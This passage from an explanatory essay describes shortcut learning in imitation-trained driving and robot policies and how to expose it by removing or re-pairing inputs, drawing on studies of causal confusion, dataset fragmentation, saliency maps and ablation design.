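# Shortcut learning in control policies and how removing inputs exposes it

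## What a shortcut in a control policy is

A control policy is a function that maps observations to actions. In a self-driving car, for instance, it can map camera images to steering angles. When the function is a neural network, engineers train it instead of writing its rules by hand. The network can then learn a rule that produces the right action by responding to something that merely accompanied that action in the training data. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut. It works as long as the two keep occurring together and fails, sometimes badly, when they stop.

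*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two neural networks with the same architecture that learn to drive by copying a human driver. One receives images of the windshield and dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both match the human's recorded actions closely, but only the network with the masked input drives well on the road. The dashboard has an indicator light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes, and the network that receives the full image has learned to brake only when that light is on. If a pedestrian steps into the road, the light is off because nobody has braked yet, so the network does not brake and the light stays off.

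This example is an illustration; the paper's experiments use other tasks, mainly small simulated control problems and Atari games. In the example, the network with more information drives worse, which de Haan and colleagues treat as the telltale symptom.

### Training and testing a policy

Both drivers in the example come from behavioural cloning, the simplest way to train a policy from demonstrations. Someone records an expert at work, as pairs of an observation $x_i$ and the expert's action $a_i$. Ordinary supervised learning then looks for the policy $\pi$ with the smallest average prediction error:

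$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\pi(x_i), a_i)$$

A behavioural clone is a network trained to imitate an expert, such as one that learns to steer from hours of dashcam video labelled with the human driver's steering angles. Its training objective doesn't measure whether the car crashes or reaches its destination. Reinforcement learning doesn't need an expert. The learner tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more of it, as when a program learns a racing game from its score alone. Cloning remains popular partly because, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, a behaviour such as grasping can be simple to demonstrate but hard to produce by designing a reward.

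There are two ways to test the resulting policy. In an open-loop test, the policy receives recorded frames, and the tester compares its outputs with the recorded actions. If the human steered five degrees left and the policy outputs four, the error is one degree. The policy then receives the next recorded frame, which is the same whatever it output. In a closed-loop test, the policy's output turns the wheels four degrees, and the next frame shows the view from wherever the car ends up.

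These tests can disagree widely. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 steering networks in CARLA, a driving simulator, and compared each network's open-loop steering error with how often it completed a trip. Among the better half of the models, the correlation had a magnitude of only 0.39 when the test frames came from one forward-facing camera on the expert's path. It rose to 0.54 when the recordings included deliberate disturbances to the driving, and to 0.77 when they included side cameras, which show the road roughly as it would look from a car that had strayed. Two of the networks had similar prediction errors, but one completed most of its trips while the other crashed in every trial, usually because it got the timing or direction of a turn wrong.

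Low open-loop error was also weak evidence of good driving in newer, harder tests. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, compared 82 model variants on longer simulated routes with more traffic situations. The two error measures that correlated best with trip success in 2018, at about 0.65, had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with a driving score that also penalises infractions. The change from trip success to driving score may explain some of the drop, but Aich and colleagues report poor correlation with trip success too. Neither study shows that shortcuts cause the gap between open-loop error and driving performance, and a crash alone is weak evidence of a shortcut.

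### A formal definition

To say exactly what a shortcut is, one has to divide the observation into parts. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, write it as $x = g(u, v)$. Here $u$ stands for the task-relevant factors, the ones that cause the right action, $v$ stands for all the others, and $g$ is whatever process turns them into an image. The right action depends on $u$ alone. A policy takes a shortcut when

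$$\pi(a \mid x) \neq \pi(a \mid u),$$

that is, when its action still depends on $v$ once $u$ is fixed. For the two drivers, $u$ includes the pedestrian and the road (the intended signal), and $v$ includes the dashboard light (the spurious cue). Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, state the same condition from the other side: an ideal policy satisfies $P(a \mid u, v) = P(a \mid u)$. Their example is a robot that picks up objects, where $u$ is the object's shape and pose and $v$ is a background texture that always appeared with that object in training.

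A policy can benefit from $v$ only if $v$ and $u$ are dependent in the training data, so that $p_{\text{train}}(u,v) \neq p_{\text{train}}(u)\,p_{\text{train}}(v)$. Xing and colleagues produced this situation on a real robot. They fine-tuned π0, a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, on two batches of data, one pairing camera viewpoint A with instruction C and the other pairing viewpoint B with instruction D. When they gave instruction D with the camera at viewpoint A, the robot carried out instruction C because it was relying on the viewpoint and ignoring the instruction.

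They also give a formula for how strong the tie is. Suppose the data consist of two equally large batches that share no viewpoints and no instructions, and that within each batch the two vary independently. The normalised mutual information between $u$ and $v$, which runs from 0 (no tie) to 1 (each fully determines the other), is then

$$\overline{I}(u,v) = \frac{4}{C + 4},$$

where $C$ adds up the entropies, in bits, of $u$ and $v$ within each batch. With one viewpoint and one instruction per batch, $C$ is zero and the tie is perfect. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common instructions per batch, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, $C$ is 8, and the value drops to one third. This measures how much of an opening the data leave. Whether a given network has used the opening is a separate question, and only the network's behaviour can answer it.

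One weakness of the definition is that somebody has to decide what belongs in $u$. It also fits the brake light a little awkwardly. Xing and colleagues assume that $v$ is statistically independent of the right action outside the training data, but a working brake light comes on whenever a competent driver brakes. Setting the light by hand breaks that link. De Haan and colleagues use causal inference notation for this, writing $p(a \mid do(x))$ for the distribution of the expert's action when an experimenter imposes the observation instead of waiting for it to occur. Switching the light on or off in front of a human driver does not change her braking. For control policies, it therefore seems better to read "once $u$ is fixed" as describing a test that holds the scene constant, changes the cue, and checks whether the action changes.

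### Why networks learn shortcuts

The idea is older than its application to robots. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes failures from across machine learning as shortcut learning, such as image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach. In the paper's smallest example, a network was trained to tell stars from moons. The stars in its training images were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right, so the network learned the positions. It did well on new images with the same layout but no better than chance when the layout changed. It could have done equally well in training by using shape, or by counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller.

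Geirhos and colleagues explain the network's use of position by saying that networks always learn the easiest solution available, and that the architecture, training data, loss function and optimiser together determine which solution is easiest. A convolutional network, for example, would not have taken the position shortcut, because it applies the same filters everywhere in the image. Without this account of what makes a solution easy, the explanation would be close to circular, since one could call whatever the network learned "easiest" after the fact.

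Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, strengthened the evidence for this claim by controlling how easy features were to extract, independently of what the network learned. They built artificial classification problems with two features and separately varied each feature's predictivity (how often it indicates the correct label) and availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input). The core feature indicated the correct label 90 per cent of the time. When a rival feature did so only 85 per cent of the time but had 64 times the amplitude in the input, deep networks relied on the rival more than a statistically optimal classifier would. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and additional layers increased it.

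All of that evidence concerns classifiers, so applying it to steering networks is an inference, though a natural one. A feature's availability is also hard to judge by looking at a scene. In one of Hermann and colleagues' image experiments, larger objects influenced the classifier more, which suggests that a small dashboard lamp would have less influence. But the lamp is probably easier to detect than a pedestrian, because it is always in the same place and has only two states, while pedestrians vary in size, pose and clothing.

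### What held-out data cannot show

The usual safeguard in machine learning is to train a model on a random part of the data and test it on the rest. This catches overfitting, where a model has in effect memorised its training examples and does poorly on new ones from the same source. It misses shortcuts, because the test examples contain the same false cue just as regularly. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Wen, Qian and colleagues, 2022) defines a shortcut solution as one that has about the same expected loss as the intended solution on the training distribution, but a far higher loss on some other distribution that the intended solution handles well. Under this definition, more testing on the training distribution cannot tell the two solutions apart.

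A rough calculation shows how few errors a policy can make by copying the brake light. Suppose the camera records ten frames a second and the driver brakes once a minute, for three seconds. The policy is wrong on the frame where braking starts, because the light is not on yet, and on the frame where braking stops. It makes 2 errors in 600 frames, which is 99.7 per cent accuracy, and it does equally well on a held-out minute of the same driver's video. It may even look better than a policy that relies on the street, since the light shows exactly when this driver chose to brake and the street does not. De Haan and colleagues saw this in the game Pong, where the policy with an added cue had a lower validation error but also a lower game score.

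The most important frame is therefore one of the rarest. Aich and colleagues give this rarity as one of three reasons for the gap between open-loop and closed-loop results. Recorded driving is almost entirely uneventful, so averaging over it hides the moments on which safety depends. Another reason is that prediction error doesn't account for consequences. Merging left when the human merged right may produce the same error as merging right when the human merged left, even though only one of those lanes has a car in it. The third reason is that errors compound once the policy is driving.

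Sensor noise can also make a policy drive badly, because a grainy image hides part of $u$. But the grain does not vary with the right action, so a policy that has learned to respond to it has overfitted, and held-out data will reveal this. A spurious cue can be present even when the image has no noise. A proxy goal is an outcome that coincided with reward in training and that the agent still seeks when the two no longer coincide, however accurately it perceives the scene. It concerns what the agent pursues rather than which cue it reads.

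### Why acting makes it worse

A policy's mistake can change the situations it faces next, whereas a classifier's mistake about one photograph has no effect on the next photograph. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the classic account of how such mistakes compound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If errors had no effect on later steps, a cloned policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in situations the expert encountered would make $T\epsilon$ errors on average over $T$ steps. But the first error can come at any step and may lead to situations the expert never demonstrated, where the policy may be wrong at every remaining step. The worst-case expected number of errors therefore grows as $T^2\epsilon$. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is up to 10 expected mistakes instead of 0.1.

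Researchers disagree about how often errors come close to this bound in practice. Foster and colleagues show that cloning with a logarithmic loss can keep error growth linear in the length of the task if the expert is deterministic and uses one fixed rule throughout, and the network can represent that rule. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that error can grow exponentially when actions are continuous, as steering angles are, even in systems that are stable on their own, because of feedback between the system and an imperfect imitator. The same paper finds that expert data with good coverage avoids the problem. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) says that the milder results apply to discrete settings and argues that they assume the imitator can match the expert more closely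 than continuous control allows.

Another limit of the optimistic result is that it describes only the policy that fits the demonstrations best. With enough data, that policy would not copy the brake light, because a policy that copies it gets the start of every stop wrong. The theorem does not cover whether training finds the best-fitting policy or ends with an easy one that is wrong on 2 frames in 600.

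Compounding error can happen without a shortcut, because small random errors are enough if they carry the policy into an unfamiliar situation. The brake-light driver fails in a familiar one, on an ordinary street with the light off, as it was in nearly all of its training frames. In the recordings, the light came on because a human driver had braked. When the policy drives, it controls the light itself, so the light indicates only what the policy has just done. The policy made 2 errors on the recorded minute, but when it drives alone, it is wrong for the whole three seconds in which it should be braking.

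### The logic of ablation

Geirhos and colleagues recount a story from animal research that they heard through personal communication. Rats seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in wall colour, which was surprising because rats barely see colour. They were in fact smelling the paint, and they could no longer tell the colours apart once the experimenters controlled for smell.

Ablation applies the same reasoning to a policy by removing the suspected cue, keeping the intended signal, and observing the behaviour. In the first driver's case, suppose the network brakes when shown a recorded frame with a pedestrian ahead and the brake light on. If the light is blacked out and the windshield is left unchanged, a network that was responding to the pedestrian should still brake. If it no longer brakes, it was depending on the blacked-out part of the dashboard.

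## Finding the cues to suspect

Blacking out the brake light is an easy test once somebody suspects that the policy relies on it. Without that suspicion, the tester faces an image with thousands of regions, too many to remove one at a time, let alone in combination. Some cues, such as the camera angle, aren't regions of the image at all. Testers therefore start with a list of suspected cues. The training data, the policy's failures and saliency maps (heat maps of the parts of an image that most affect a network's output) can all add to the list, but none of them proves that the policy uses a cue.

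### Looking for pairings in the data

A tester can check the data before anyone trains a policy for pairings such as one camera per task or one room per object. For a small dataset, it is enough to count episodes in a grid with tasks along one side and cameras, rooms, operators or times of day along the other. An empty cell is a combination missing from the training data. If only the diagonal contains episodes, the cue alone identifies the task.

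Xing and colleagues looked for this structure in Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of over a million robot episodes from many separately recorded datasets. They examined 27 of those sub-datasets, a selection that the developers of several large robot policies have used for training. Counting by hand is impractical at that size, so they measured similarity instead. Pretrained vision networks turned the first image of each episode into a feature vector, a list of numbers that comes out similar for similar images. The diversity of a sub-dataset $D$ is then

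$$S_{\text{diversity}} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{z,z' \sim D}\left[e^{-t\|z-z'\|^2}\right]},$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the vectors of two randomly drawn episodes and $t$ sets how close two images must be to count as alike. If all the images are identical, the exponential is always 1 and so is the diversity, which is its minimum. Disparity uses the same formula but draws $z$ and $z'$ from different sub-datasets. When disparity is high relative to diversity, the data form tight clumps with gaps between them, which Xing and colleagues call fragmentation.

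The robot sub-datasets were far less diverse than ordinary collections of images or captioned images. Even DROID, a newer robot dataset whose creators aimed for variety, was several orders of magnitude less diverse than those collections. Open X-Embodiment had higher disparity than the image collections when $t$ was large and lower disparity when $t$ was small. Xing and colleagues explain that robot scenes all look roughly alike because most are indoor tabletops, but scenes from different sub-datasets almost never look closely alike. Only 165 of the 182,158 tasks occurred in more than one sub-dataset.

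A cluster in the data is suspect only if it correlates with the task. In the Language Table sub-dataset, the lighting changed occasionally but independently of the task, so the resulting image clusters carry no information about what the robot should do. In the Berkeley AutoLab UR5 sub-dataset, the background changed as people moved around the laboratory, and those changes happened to coincide with changes of task. That makes the background a cue to suspect, but a tester wouldn't find it by comparing sub-datasets, because the correlation is within a single one.

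### Measuring how tight a pairing is

The formula $4/(C+4)$ for the normalised mutual information between $u$ and $v$ puts a number on such pairings. Its derivation (Proposition 3.1 in the paper) is short, and it helps to know where the number comes from before relying on it. When two equally large batches share no viewpoints and no instructions, the viewpoint identifies the batch, which is exactly one bit of information. Within a batch, the viewpoint carries no further information about the instruction, because the proposition assumes that the two vary independently there. So the mutual information $I(u,v)$ is 1 bit, whatever the batches contain. The entropy of each factor over the whole dataset is its average entropy within the batches plus that same bit:

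$$H(u) = \frac{H(u_1)+H(u_2)}{2} + 1, \qquad H(v) = \frac{H(v_1)+H(v_2)}{2} + 1.$$

Normalising means dividing $2I(u,v)$ by $H(u)+H(v)$. With $C$ as the sum of the four within-batch entropies, this gives $2/(C/2+2)$, or $4/(C+4)$.

If each factor takes $k$ equally likely values in each batch, all four entropies equal $\log_2 k$ and the formula simplifies to $1/(1+\log_2 k)$. The value is 1 with one viewpoint and one instruction per batch, 0.5 with two of each, and 0.2 with sixteen of each.

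This decline comes entirely from the denominator. With sixteen viewpoints and sixteen instructions per batch, the viewpoint still identifies the batch with certainty and so rules out half of the 32 instructions, but it no longer singles out one. That makes the shortcut less useful, though it may remain useful enough if the instructions in a batch call for similar movements, for instance because all the objects in that batch were on the left of the table. A low value is therefore a weak reason to remove a cue from the list.

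Real data also violate the proposition's assumptions. The UR5 background violates independence within a batch. Xing and colleagues created a similar dependence in simulation by giving each task its own camera viewpoint. Although they had raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10, the policy's success rate on new combinations of viewpoint and task fell to zero.

Real batches may also share some values, which weakens the tie between viewpoint and instruction. Suppose each batch has one viewpoint and two equally common instructions. If all four instructions are different, the normalised mutual information is 0.67, and if one instruction occurs in both batches, it is 0.4. Xing and colleagues give a general upper bound for overlapping batches, which drops to zero once every viewpoint and every instruction occurs in both. As stated, this bound is too low, because it ignores whether a shared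 value is equally common in the two batches. Suppose the first batch uses viewpoint A in 99 per cent of its episodes and, independently, instruction C in 99 per cent, while the second uses viewpoint B and instruction D at the same rates. In the remaining 1 per cent, each batch uses the other's viewpoint or instruction. The bound is then zero, but the actual value is about 0.86, so viewpoint is still a suspect cue despite the few episodes that cross over.

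None of these numbers shows which cues a network uses, and Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't identified the ones that policies trained on the full collection rely on. Their guess is that the first cues to check are those that differ greatly between batches, because a larger difference produces a larger gradient early in training. They derive this only for a linear model, but it fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that deep networks over-rely on high-amplitude features. In Open X-Embodiment, images differ more between sub-datasets than instructions do, so it makes sense to suspect visual cues first.

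### When a pairing becomes a shortcut

To see whether policies would use such a pairing, Xing and colleagues built one into LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The arm has to put a bowl on a plate, and the tasks differ in where the bowl starts. They used two batches of demonstrations, each with its own starting positions and range of camera angles. They then tested the policies with the camera ranges swapped.

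The researchers recorded a shortcut score as well as success. People watched a video of each trial and scored it 1 if the robot ignored its instruction and went for the other batch's target, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it attempted the right task, even unsuccessfully. The three policies tested were Diffusion Policy, which receives only images, and two vision-language-action models (VLAs), which receive images and a written instruction. One VLA, MiniVLA, was trained from scratch, and the other, π0, was already pretrained on large robot datasets.

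All three policies failed every swapped test when the ranges of camera angles were narrow or far apart. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together first lowered the shortcut score, then raised success above zero. Pretraining did not stop π0 from learning the shortcut. More starting positions per batch also helped the two VLAs but not Diffusion Policy, possibly because it had no instruction to use in place of the viewpoint. Xing and colleagues chose the camera angles to find the point where behaviour changed, so the results don't measure how often shortcuts arise in ordinary training.

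In their test with a physical robot that followed the viewpoint instead of its instruction, the two instructions were to put a tissue bag or a snack bag on a plate. Both bags were on the table in every demonstration, so the robot could not have inferred the task from which object was present. There were 20 demonstrations per batch and ten trials per test condition. In a similar set-up, they compared two ways of loosening the pairing:

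| Training data for π0 | Shortcut score | Success on swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two batches, each with its own viewpoint and object | 0.6 | 20% |
| The same, plus a third object filmed from both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |
| The same two batches, plus synthetic images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

Adding a third object, whose task was shown from both viewpoints, was enough to improve the policy even though nobody filmed the original two objects from the missing viewpoints. But these demonstrations also added training data, and the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the extra data and how much from breaking the pairing between task and viewpoint.

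Another form of augmentation cut objects out of the images and pasted them into each other's scenes. On the physical robot, this lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25. In SIMPLER, a simulator that recreates the scenes of two well-known robot datasets, the score fell only from 1.0 to 0.68, so the policy still mostly followed the scene. Tong and colleagues also found that robustness does not rise steadily as the share of synthetic data grows, so adding more may not help.

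### Symptoms in the policy's behaviour

Often the policy already exists and the tester knows little about its data. Its behaviour can then suggest what to put on the list:

- An extra input makes the policy worse, as the dashboard did for the driver in the brake-light example. The suspects are whatever the new input contains that the old one did not. A bigger input can also just need more data, so this symptom is stronger when the policy still fits the training data well.
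- Validation error falls while driving gets worse. De Haan and colleagues saw the equivalent in Pong, and inputs that carry traces of the policy's recent actions are the usual suspects. Open-loop error is a poor guide to driving anyway, so one such pair of models may mean little.
- Failures cluster at one place, camera angle or time of day. Something peculiar to that condition may be misleading the policy, or the condition may simply be hard. A policy that fails in a dark tunnel may just be unable to make out the road.
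- The policy does the wrong thing well. Xing and colleagues instructed three policies in SIMPLER to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the sub-datasets in their training data. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, which is a task from a different sub-dataset.
- A change that ought to matter has little effect. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, replaced the target object's name in a robot's instructions, and for some of these edits the robot largely carried on with the original task.

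Of these, competent performance of the wrong task seems the most informative. A policy that can't make out the scene should hesitate or fumble. One that reaches smoothly for a can when asked to move a spoon has probably mistaken the scene for one where the can was the right target, so the tester can look for what the two scenes have in common. The shortcut score is therefore more useful here than the success rate, which is zero both for a policy that always reaches for the wrong object and for one that always drops the right one.

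Sorting failures by one condition at a time can miss a shortcut. Suppose that with each of two cameras, a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 trials on that camera's usual task and in 2 of 20 on the other camera's task. Each camera and each task then has 20 successes in 40 trials, so neither camera looks worse and neither task looks harder. The pattern appears only when the tester sorts the trials by camera and task together, in the same kind of grid as for the training data.

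### What a saliency map measures

A saliency map gives each part of an image a number for how much it affects the output. The gradient method takes the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel, $|\partial f(x)/\partial x_i|$, which measures the effect of a tiny change in that pixel. The perturbation method alters a whole region $R$, usually by blurring it, and compares the outputs:

$$s_R = \|f(x) - f(x_{\text{blurred at }R})\|$$

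If a network steers 4 degrees left on the original image and 2.5 degrees left when a parked lorry is blurred, the lorry's saliency is the difference, 1.5 degrees. Blurring each part of the image in turn gives the heat map. Some researchers mask whole objects instead. Others display attention, the weights a transformer network gives each image patch when it computes an action.

These maps can reveal real shortcuts. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how Lapuschkin and colleagues found an image classifier relying on a label printed at the bottom of the picture instead of the object in it. The difficult part is inferring from a bright patch on the map what the network has learned.

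Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers use saliency maps to explain agents trained by reinforcement learning. Of the 90 papers they surveyed, 11 made a total of 46 claims using saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with any further experiment.

Atrey and colleagues then ran such experiments themselves on two Atari games, using versions that let them edit the game's state. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and agents often open a tunnel so that the ball can get behind it. The saliency map for one frame was bright around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should move with the tunnel. When they shifted the wall sideways, the area grew dimmer if the tunnel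 moved left and brighter if it moved right. The pattern also changed when they mirrored the whole scene, including the ball and paddle. The map was therefore not evidence that the agent had learned a general rule about tunnels, though the agent may still respond to a tunnel in one particular position.

In the maze game Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. A tester should suspect this cue because the game is deterministic, so the score could mark how far the agent has got in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways, such as freezing it or replacing it with random numbers, and measured the reward over the first 1,000 steps. Every change lowered the reward, by different amounts, often because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. Across the interventions, the correlations between the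 change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant.

The Amidar result is arguably a partial success for saliency. The map highlighted an unexpected cue, the score, and the agent did depend on it. But the score's brightness on the map didn't show how much harm a given change to it would do, or whether the agent was using it to follow a memorised route or in some other way. The study's conclusion was that saliency maps are good for exploring and bad for explaining, which makes them roughly adequate for listing suspect cues.

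Their third experiment shows that people can misread saliency maps. While watching Amidar, the researchers had the impression that enemies became more salient as they got closer to the player. But measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency. All three experiments used one type of agent, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other networks.

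### Saliency and attention in robot and driving policies

Newer work on robots also supports using attention maps cautiously. Shi and colleagues measured attention in two VLAs, π0.5 and OpenVLA, during simulated two-step tasks. In both models, about 60 per cent of the attention fell on the robot and the relevant objects, and it moved sensibly from one object to the next, for example from a stove to the pot that belonged on it. Masking the background nevertheless lowered the average success of every model they tested, although someone looking at the maps might conclude that the policies were ignoring it. The maps also gave little hint of a large difference between the two VLAs. Replacing the target object with background lowered the average success of π0.5 by 76 percentage points, more than any other mask did. The same change lowered OpenVLA's success by 48 points, but masking the robot's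 body lowered it by 69. Masked images also look unusual, which could account for part of any of these drops.

*DTP* (2026) reports that three VLAs put more attention on irrelevant regions in failed episodes than in successful ones, and *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a similar shift towards the background just before failed manipulations. *DTP* treats the stray attention as a cause of failure. The comparison alone can't establish that, because a robot that has already gone wrong also receives unusual images, which could scatter its attention. Comparing attention maps from failed and successful runs is still an easy way to find suspects, namely background regions that receive high attention only in the failures.

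Attribution methods can also miss the cause of an error. *Output Type Before Quality* (2026) describes a driving policy whose trajectory deviated by 32 metres when experimenters artificially brightened its input as it approached a stop signal at low speed. SHAP, a method that divides the credit for an output among the inputs, ranked the brightness change only eighth, and four of its top five entries described the shape of the trajectory. A tester who took the top five as suspects would have missed the cause. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, add that saliency maps for driving highlight only the most prominent of the several factors behind a decision, and show where it is but not what the network has represented there. They instead break the network's internal activity into separate components and suppress each one individually. Suppressing components linked to errors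 improved collision avoidance and compliance with traffic lights. This may be another way to find suspects, though it needs access to the network's internals.

According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of medical imaging, earlier work by Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency methods can be insensitive to a network's parameters, so some maps may hardly depend on what the network has learned. A tester can guard against this by comparing the effect of masking the bright region with that of masking an equally large region elsewhere. *See like a Robot* (2026) did this for a robot policy whose input stores a position in space for every pixel. The gradient map was bright on the target object. Masking the target and the robot lowered success below the roughly 52 per cent that the policy kept when the mask covered an irrelevant area of the same size or the same number of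 scattered pixels.

A suspicion is only useful if an experiment could prove it wrong. Atrey and colleagues recommend writing each claim from a saliency map in a fixed form that states the salient feature, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and the behaviour that should result. The same form works for suspicions from the data or from symptoms. For example, "The network attends to the dashboard" is too vague to test, but "The network has learned to read the brake light, and so it will fail to brake for a pedestrian when the light is dark" can be tested by darkening the light and keeping the rest of the scene the same. If the network still brakes for the pedestrian, the suspicion is wrong.

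## Choosing how to remove an input

Painting the brake light black sets the cue to "off" instead of removing it, because dark is one of the lamp's two normal states, and in the training data it meant that nobody was braking. This is fine for the pedestrian test, which checks whether the network brakes while the lamp is dark. It works badly for an average over recorded driving. In the minute of video with one three-second stop, the lamp is already dark in about 570 of the 600 frames, so painting it black leaves about 95 per cent of the video unchanged.

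The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that replacing pixels with a fixed value may not remove the information in them, and that researchers don't agree on the best way to erase part of an image. The right method depends on what the tester wants to know.

### Ways to remove an input

For the brake-light driver, the options look like this:

| Method | What the tester does | Question it can answer |
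|---|---|---|
| Cropping | Cuts the dashboard off the bottom of every frame | Can a policy drive from the view through the windshield? |
| Flat colour or noise | Covers the lamp with black, the average colour or random pixels | Does the policy need anything in this region? |
| Blur or mosaic | Smears the lamp or turns it into coarse blocks | Does it need the detail, or is a rough impression enough? |
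| Reconstructed background | Paints in plain dashboard where the lamp was | Does it need the lamp when nothing in the picture looks missing? |
| Replacement | Pastes in the dashboard from another drive | Does it matter that the dashboard belongs to this moment? |
| Withholding a channel | Disconnects a separate dashboard camera | Does it use this source at all? |
| Re-pairing | Shows an empty road with the lamp lit | Which does it follow when the road and the lamp disagree? |

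Cropping removes the same strip from every frame, so the cut itself carries no information. But it changes the image size, and if the tester stretches the remaining image to fit the network's input, the road has different proportions than it had in training. Cropping therefore works best when the tester trains a new policy on the cropped images.

Fills that look more natural tend to remove less. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found that blurring parts of a photograph disturbed an image classifier less than filling them with flat colours did, but that a person could still roughly tell what a fully blurred photograph showed. A blurred brake light is still a red glow, so a policy that keeps working when the light is blurred may still be using it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* nevertheless favours blurring and inpainting, in which a second model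 fills the hole with plausible content. Inpainted images are worth checking, because the second model may well paint in a lit brake light.

The outline of a mask can also reveal the cue it is meant to hide. If a black patch follows a robot's gripper around the image, a policy trained on such images can learn to infer the gripper's position from the patch. A fixed rectangle covering everywhere the gripper might go avoids this leak but hides more of the scene.

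Withholding a whole channel is difficult because most networks need a number in every input slot. If a zero replaces a missing speed reading, for example, it indicates that the car is standing still. Transformers can avoid this problem for images because they process an image as a set of patches, and the tester can leave some patches out.

Replacement keeps each part of the input familiar and breaks only the connection between the parts. If the tester picks the other drive at random, though, the lamp will usually be off in both drives, so most trials test nothing. Re-pairing deliberately combines a cue and an intended signal that call for different actions. Xing and colleagues did this by swapping instructions and camera viewpoints, which showed that the viewpoint was controlling the robot. A mask would hardly have shown this so directly. But the tester has to be able to produce the combination,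 which on a real robot can mean moving a camera. A policy that follows the road when the road and lamp disagree may also rely on the lamp in fog.

### Testing the policy or training another one

All of these methods except the crop are easy to apply to a policy already trained with the input. This is called test-time ablation, and it tests whether that policy uses the input. In a retraining ablation, the tester trains a second policy without the input and compares the two to find out whether the task can be done without it.

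An artificial example shows how far apart the answers can be. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, generated inputs of 16 numbers each by the rule

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10},$$

where the label depends on whether $z$ is positive, $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ are noise, and $\mathbf{a}$ is zero except in its first four entries. Only four of the 16 numbers therefore carry any trace of the label. When Hooker and colleagues removed the other 12 first, a linear model trained on all 16 quickly got worse. Models retrained on the reduced inputs lost nothing until the removal reached the four informative numbers.

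Hooker and colleagues treat the first result as a mistake because it makes useless inputs look important, but the formula suggests that the original model probably did depend on them. The noise $\eta$ affects all 16 numbers and is much larger than the signal, so a linear model can use the 12 "useless" numbers to estimate the noise and subtract it. The retrained models could do the same subtraction with the four numbers they had left. If so, both tests were correct, but the first measured which inputs the original model depended on, while the second measured which inputs a retrained model could do without.

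Retraining can mislead a tester who takes the result as evidence about the original network. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives an example with two pixels, where the label equals the first pixel. A rule that always deletes the first pixel, without consulting a trained network, reduces the retrained network to chance accuracy. This drop reflects the information in the data, regardless of which pixels the original network used.

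Running both tests gives four possible outcomes:

| | The retrained policy succeeds without the input | The retrained policy fails without the input |
|---|---|---|
| **The original policy fails without it** | The policy uses something the task doesn't require. Suspect a shortcut, or a bad reaction to the mask. | The input carries something the task requires, so it is probably part of the intended signal. |
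| **The original policy succeeds without it** | The input is unnecessary, or another input duplicates it. | The original policy has shown that the task is possible without the input. Suspect the retraining. |

The brake-light driver belongs in the top-left cell, but a policy with a useful redundant input can end up there too. For example, a robot with two good cameras may depend on both, yet learn to work with one if retrained. Whether the removed input is a shortcut then depends on whether it will stay reliable in use, which ablation can't show. The retrained policy may also have learned a different shortcut. The evidence against the removed input is stronger if the retrained policy outperforms the original on the road, as the driver without a dashboard does. This comparison has to be closed-loop, because the lamp can make the original look better on recorded frames.

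The top-right cell includes "probably" because the demonstrations may reflect information the sensors missed. If the human braked for things outside the camera's view, only the lamp would predict those stops. A policy without the lamp would fail to make them, and the fix would be to add another sensor.

Redundancy is the main worry in the bottom-left cell. The speedometer also shows that the car is slowing, so a policy without the lamp could still use the speedometer to copy the driver's braking. Hooker and colleagues found that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information is removed, which is a reason to remove related suspect inputs together as well as one by one. The bottom-right cell should be rare, but it can occur if the training run went badly, or if the input helped the first policy to learn but was not needed afterwards.

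### When the mask itself causes the failure

The original policy has usually not been trained on masked images. It may fail on one because the image is unlike its training data, even if it didn't need anything behind the mask.

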